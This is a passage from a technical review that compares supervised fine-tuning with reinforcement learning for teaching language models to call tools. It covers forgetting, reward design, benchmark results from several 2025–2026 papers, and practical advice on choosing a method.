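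RL also depended on the earlier SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. But after too much SFT on the old rule, RL could not restore performance under the new one.

### Why RL forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how SFT and RL on a new task affect a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on maths, science questions and tool calls, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new task with almost no loss on the others. With SFT on tool calls, the model kept some of its old abilities at first but lost them quickly as its tool-call accuracy rose.

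Their explanation starts from the fact that a task usually has several correct answers. Suppose a model asked about Paris writes "Paris, France" 60% of the time, "Paris, FR" 10% of the time and a wrong location 30% of the time, and the weather service accepts both correct forms. RL that rewards any working call removes the wrong locations and can leave the two correct forms at 6 to 1. SFT on examples that always use "Paris, FR" moves all the probability to that form. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new probabilities q are from the old probabilities p:

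```
KL = sum of q · ln(q / p)

after RL:   ln(1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.36
after SFT:  ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30
```

Both models always make a working call, but SFT has moved the model more than six times as far from its starting point as RL has. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model.

This distance, measured only on the new task, also predicted how much a model forgot. In a small network trained on images of digits and clothing, it explained 93% to 96% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the direction of measurement. Changes in the weights explained at most 58%, even when each change counted in proportion to its importance for the old task, as in the earlier formula with H. In language models, the distance explained 71% of the variation.

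SFT can get much the same protection by training a model on its own correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues did this on the science questions, with no penalty for wrong answers, and the results were similar to GRPO's. A method that contrasted good and bad answers from other models behaved like ordinary SFT. The protection therefore came from training on the model's own outputs rather than from negative examples. Kovalenko and Redchych also found no general benefit from negative examples. These results are a strong argument for rejection sampling, which keeps only a model's correct answers for training.

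### Rewards for tool calls

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, applied GRPO to 4,000 examples from ToolACE, xLAM and a version of the Hammer data with randomised tool names. A response earns 1 point for the right format and between −3 and 3 for its calls:

```
reward for calls = 6 · (points earned / points possible) − 3
```

The weather call is worth up to four points, one for the function name, one for the argument names and one for each of the two values. A call with the wrong unit earns three of them, so its reward is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5, plus 1 for format. Partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group in which no attempt is fully correct, as long as some score higher than others.

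They compared this with SFT on the same 4,000 examples, and with SFT on 400 of them followed by RL. These are overall BFCL scores:

| Model | Original | SFT | RL | Short SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 42.5 |

RL clearly beat SFT with all three Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. The gap was largest at 7B, partly because SFT made the model worse. On API-Bank, another test of tool calls, the same model scored 62.5% originally, 47.1% after SFT and 64.7% after RL, so nearly all of RL's lead there came from SFT lowering the score. The pattern was the same on questions that required web searches, which the training data didn't cover. The model scored 69.6% on these originally, 30.4% after SFT and 72.0% after RL.

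RL also used far more computation. With four attempts per request over 15 epochs, each model made about 240,000 attempts.

*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) describes models trained with a simpler reward, given only when a response's format and tool call are both right. The call with the wrong unit would earn no reward. The developers used about 63,000 examples to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, which beat existing models on BFCL, API-Bank and a third benchmark. The examples don't need written reasoning from a teacher, because the model develops its own and the reward checks only the format and the call.

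Other papers now cite this work as evidence that imitation transfers poorly. *MATCH* (2026), for example, cites it as evidence of poor transfer to unseen tools and unfamiliar arguments. But Laskar and colleagues point out that neither *ToolRL* nor *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* systematically compared RL with LoRA-based SFT on matched data across many model sizes and training sets.

### A comparison with equal data

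Laskar and colleagues made that comparison with six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They trained on xLAM, ToolACE, Glaive or a mixture of the three, and tested every model on examples held out from each set. One method was SFT with LoRA and another was GRPO, each using all the training examples for up to two epochs. A third used half the examples for SFT and the other half for GRPO. An answer counted as correct only if every call matched the reference, apart from trivial differences such as capitalization.

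These are the average scores across the six sizes when the training and test examples came from the same set:

| Set | Original | SFT with LoRA | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 73.7 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| ToolACE | 26.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Glaive | 44.1 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 44.3 |

SFT was best in 15 of the 18 combinations of model size and dataset, GRPO in two, and SFT followed by GRPO in one. SFT never lowered a model's score on these tests. Its lead was clear on xLAM but negligible on Glaive.

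When the training and test sets differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 cases, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6. On average, GRPO led SFT by less than one point. However, 18 of the 54 cases trained on the mixture, which contains examples from the same set as the test. In the other 36, GRPO was best in 25 and SFT in 8, and GRPO's average lead over SFT was 1.4 points.

GRPO's median lead was 2.2 points, but some individual results differed greatly in both directions. GRPO on ToolACE lowered the 32-billion-weight model's xLAM score from 78.3% to 57.0%, while SFT on the same data raised it to 81.5%. Two other model sizes had similar drops after GRPO. The reverse happened on Glaive, where SFT lowered the 1.7-billion-weight model's xLAM score from 68.1% to 43.5%, while GRPO raised it to 72.8%.

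One possible cause of the collapse is the large number of ToolACE and Glaive examples without a tool call. These examples may have taught the models to call tools too rarely, which would hurt them on xLAM, where every request needs a call. GRPO may have encouraged this on ToolACE, because the reward gave full marks for correctly making no call, which is easier than getting every argument right. But some model sizes didn't collapse, so the collapse may be partly due to chance.

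The choice of training set mattered at least as much as the method. Laskar and colleagues report that it changed accuracy by up to 55 points when training and test data matched, but that figure seems to come from comparing scores on tests of different difficulty. With the same model size, method and test, changing the training set made a difference of at most about 45 points in their results. Training on the mixture gave scores close to those from the best specialised set on every test and avoided the worst failures, so it is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know what requests users will make.

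They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the 4-billion-weight model:

| Set | Original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 76.6 | 88.0 | 80.4 |
| ToolACE | 28.1 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| Glaive | 45.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 |

Full fine-tuning on ToolACE made the model worse at ToolACE itself. Laskar and colleagues take this as evidence that LoRA better preserves existing abilities, but the settings may also not have suited full fine-tuning. Laskar and colleagues describe only one learning rate for each method, and the earlier dispute over forgetting showed how much the learning rate can matter.

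The comparison has other limits. All the models come from one family and had already been trained as assistants, so the results may not hold for base models. Exact matching favours SFT, because a model can gain points by copying a dataset's conventions, such as its date format, even when another format would work. The tests also score calls without checking whether the agent finishes a task. GRPO used more computation than SFT on the same amount of data, since it made eight attempts per request. The combined method gave each stage only half the data, so its poor results don't show what RL would add after a full round of SFT.

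### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Laskar and colleagues found SFT best when the test resembled the training data, but Chu and colleagues changed the rules for the test, and *ToolRL* used separate benchmarks. When Laskar and colleagues changed the dataset, GRPO usually won too. This doesn't explain why its lead was typically about 2 points instead of 10 or 20.

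How much better RL looks than SFT probably depends largely on the quality of the SFT baseline. RL looks much better when SFT damages the model, as it did with the 7B model in *ToolRL*. *ToolRL* also lists almost identical BFCL results for its 3B and 7B models after SFT on 400 examples, including the same overall score. This looks like a copying error and makes that baseline hard to trust.

The starting model also matters. The original Qwen2.5 and Llama models in *ToolRL* scored between 19 and 42 on BFCL, partly because the smaller ones often failed to produce a valid call. Qwen3 models already got 66% to 78% of the xLAM requests exactly right, which left less for either method to improve.

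Changing the prompt can affect scores as much as training does. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, added a few instructions for multi-turn tasks to BFCL's standard prompt, which helped Qwen3-4B about as much as RL typically does, or more. They also found that models scored 6 to 8 points higher on multi-turn tests when the conversation used their own chat template than when the whole history was put in one user message, as in *ToolRL*. Some of the gains in *ToolRL* may therefore come from learning to handle an unfamiliar layout. Changing only the random seed moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3 points, so a lead of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence for either method.

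### Combining a teacher with practice

Long tasks are hard for both methods. SFT trains the model to copy one recorded solution, while RL gives it a single reward after many decisions and often no successes to learn from. *PACT* tries to address both problems. The model first attempts each task without help, and a program scores the attempts. During the update, the software adds a successful teacher trajectory to the model's input and recalculates the probability of each token in the model's own attempt. The rewards stay the same. *PACT* also uses the gradually weakening SFT loss described earlier. The developers use ordinary RL for 40% of the tasks so that the model doesn't come to rely on a solution it won't have after training.

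The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. FTRL and ToolHop test models on tasks that need several tool calls, and the BFCL column averages scores for multi-turn conversations, web search and memory. MatchTIR is an RL method that assigns credit to individual steps.

| Training | FTRL | BFCL | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 17.3 | 31.9 |
| SFT on teacher trajectories | 24.7 | 13.2 | 30.3 |
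| GRPO | 30.8 | 15.5 | 34.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 27.6 | 16.2 | 43.8 |
| MatchTIR | 31.6 | 18.8 | 47.5 |
| SFT, then MatchTIR | 32.0 | 18.3 | 47.3 |
| PACT | 36.6 | 21.3 | 49.6 |

PACT beat MatchTIR by 2 to 5 points on each benchmark. The teacher's data seems to have helped only when the model could see the worked solution during RL. In a version without the ordinary-RL tasks, adding the SFT loss to standard RL lowered the FTRL score from 31.6 to 30.2, but adding it to RL with the solution visible raised the score from 31.9 to 33.2. The experiments used small models and at most ten turns per task, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to software projects that take a hundred turns.

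Yang and colleagues used *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model scores each token the student model generates, to restore weakened abilities. Suppose the student gives "fahrenheit" a probability of 0.70 and generates it, but the teacher gives it 0.10. The token's score is ln 0.10 − ln 0.70, or about −1.9, while tokens to which both models give similar probabilities score about 0. GRPO would instead give every token in the failed attempt the same negative score, including the correct function name.

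This more precise feedback can speed up training. On difficult chat prompts, Yang and colleagues raised their model's score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps of distillation, while RL with a preference-based reward reached 80.7 after 160 steps. They don't isolate the effect of the feedback on long tool tasks. The self-distillation row in the *PACT* results offers more direct evidence. Using the same model as the teacher, with a worked solution in its input, raised the ToolHop score by 12 points but slightly lowered the other two.

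Du and colleagues kept to SFT but borrowed two features of RL for Palmyra x6, their 744-billion-weight agent model. They trained the model on trajectories it had produced with a hint from a teacher, and penalised it for moving away from a frozen copy of the original. Their loss also multiplies each token's contribution by its current probability p, which changes the push on the correct token from 1 − p to p(1 − p). In the earlier four-token example, the push on "celsius" would be about twice that on the function name instead of seven and a half times. A token that the model finds very unlikely would have almost no effect, whether it is wrong or just comes from an unfamiliar format, so this loss suits a model that already has most of the skill. Palmyra x6 scored 32 points higher on MCP-Atlas than the company's previous default model, but we can't tell from that comparison how much of the gain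 came from the loss.

### Choosing a method

SFT is still the natural first step for a base model. For a finished assistant that will use known tools in a known format, SFT with LoRA is usually the better choice too. It was the most accurate method on familiar requests in Laskar and colleagues' experiments, and it doesn't require the model to generate attempts during training. It is especially suitable when the receiving software accepts only one exact format, because the aim is then to copy that format.

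RL is more attractive when the tools will change, when a task has many valid solutions, or when the model has to keep its other abilities. The developer needs tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and a reliable way to score the results. Such tasks can be scarce. Liu and colleagues started with 63,000 single-turn requests, and only 2,300 remained after they cleaned the data and removed requests that were too easy or too hard. Even then, during much of training, only about 20% of the requests had attempts that received different rewards. They saved computation by skipping requests whose attempts had all succeeded in a recent epoch, since the model usually continued to solve them.

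If a program can check answers but RL is too costly or complicated, SFT on the model's own successful attempts is a sensible compromise. Tasks the model never completes still need teacher trajectories, either for ordinary SFT or for a combined method such as *PACT*.

A further round of SFT before RL often isn't worthwhile for a model that already writes valid calls. It rarely gave the best result in Laskar and colleagues' experiments, did worse than RL alone in *ToolRL*, and made little difference to MatchTIR. It makes more sense when the model lacks a behaviour altogether. *ToolVision* (2026), on models that use image tools, notes that in practice RL mostly refines behaviours that SFT has already introduced.

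RL can also help a model decide whether a tool is worth calling, which models learn poorly from SFT on a teacher's decisions. Before RL, *ToolVision* compares the model's attempts at each question with and without tools. It then uses a reward that favours tool calls only on questions where they helped, and penalises overuse on the others.
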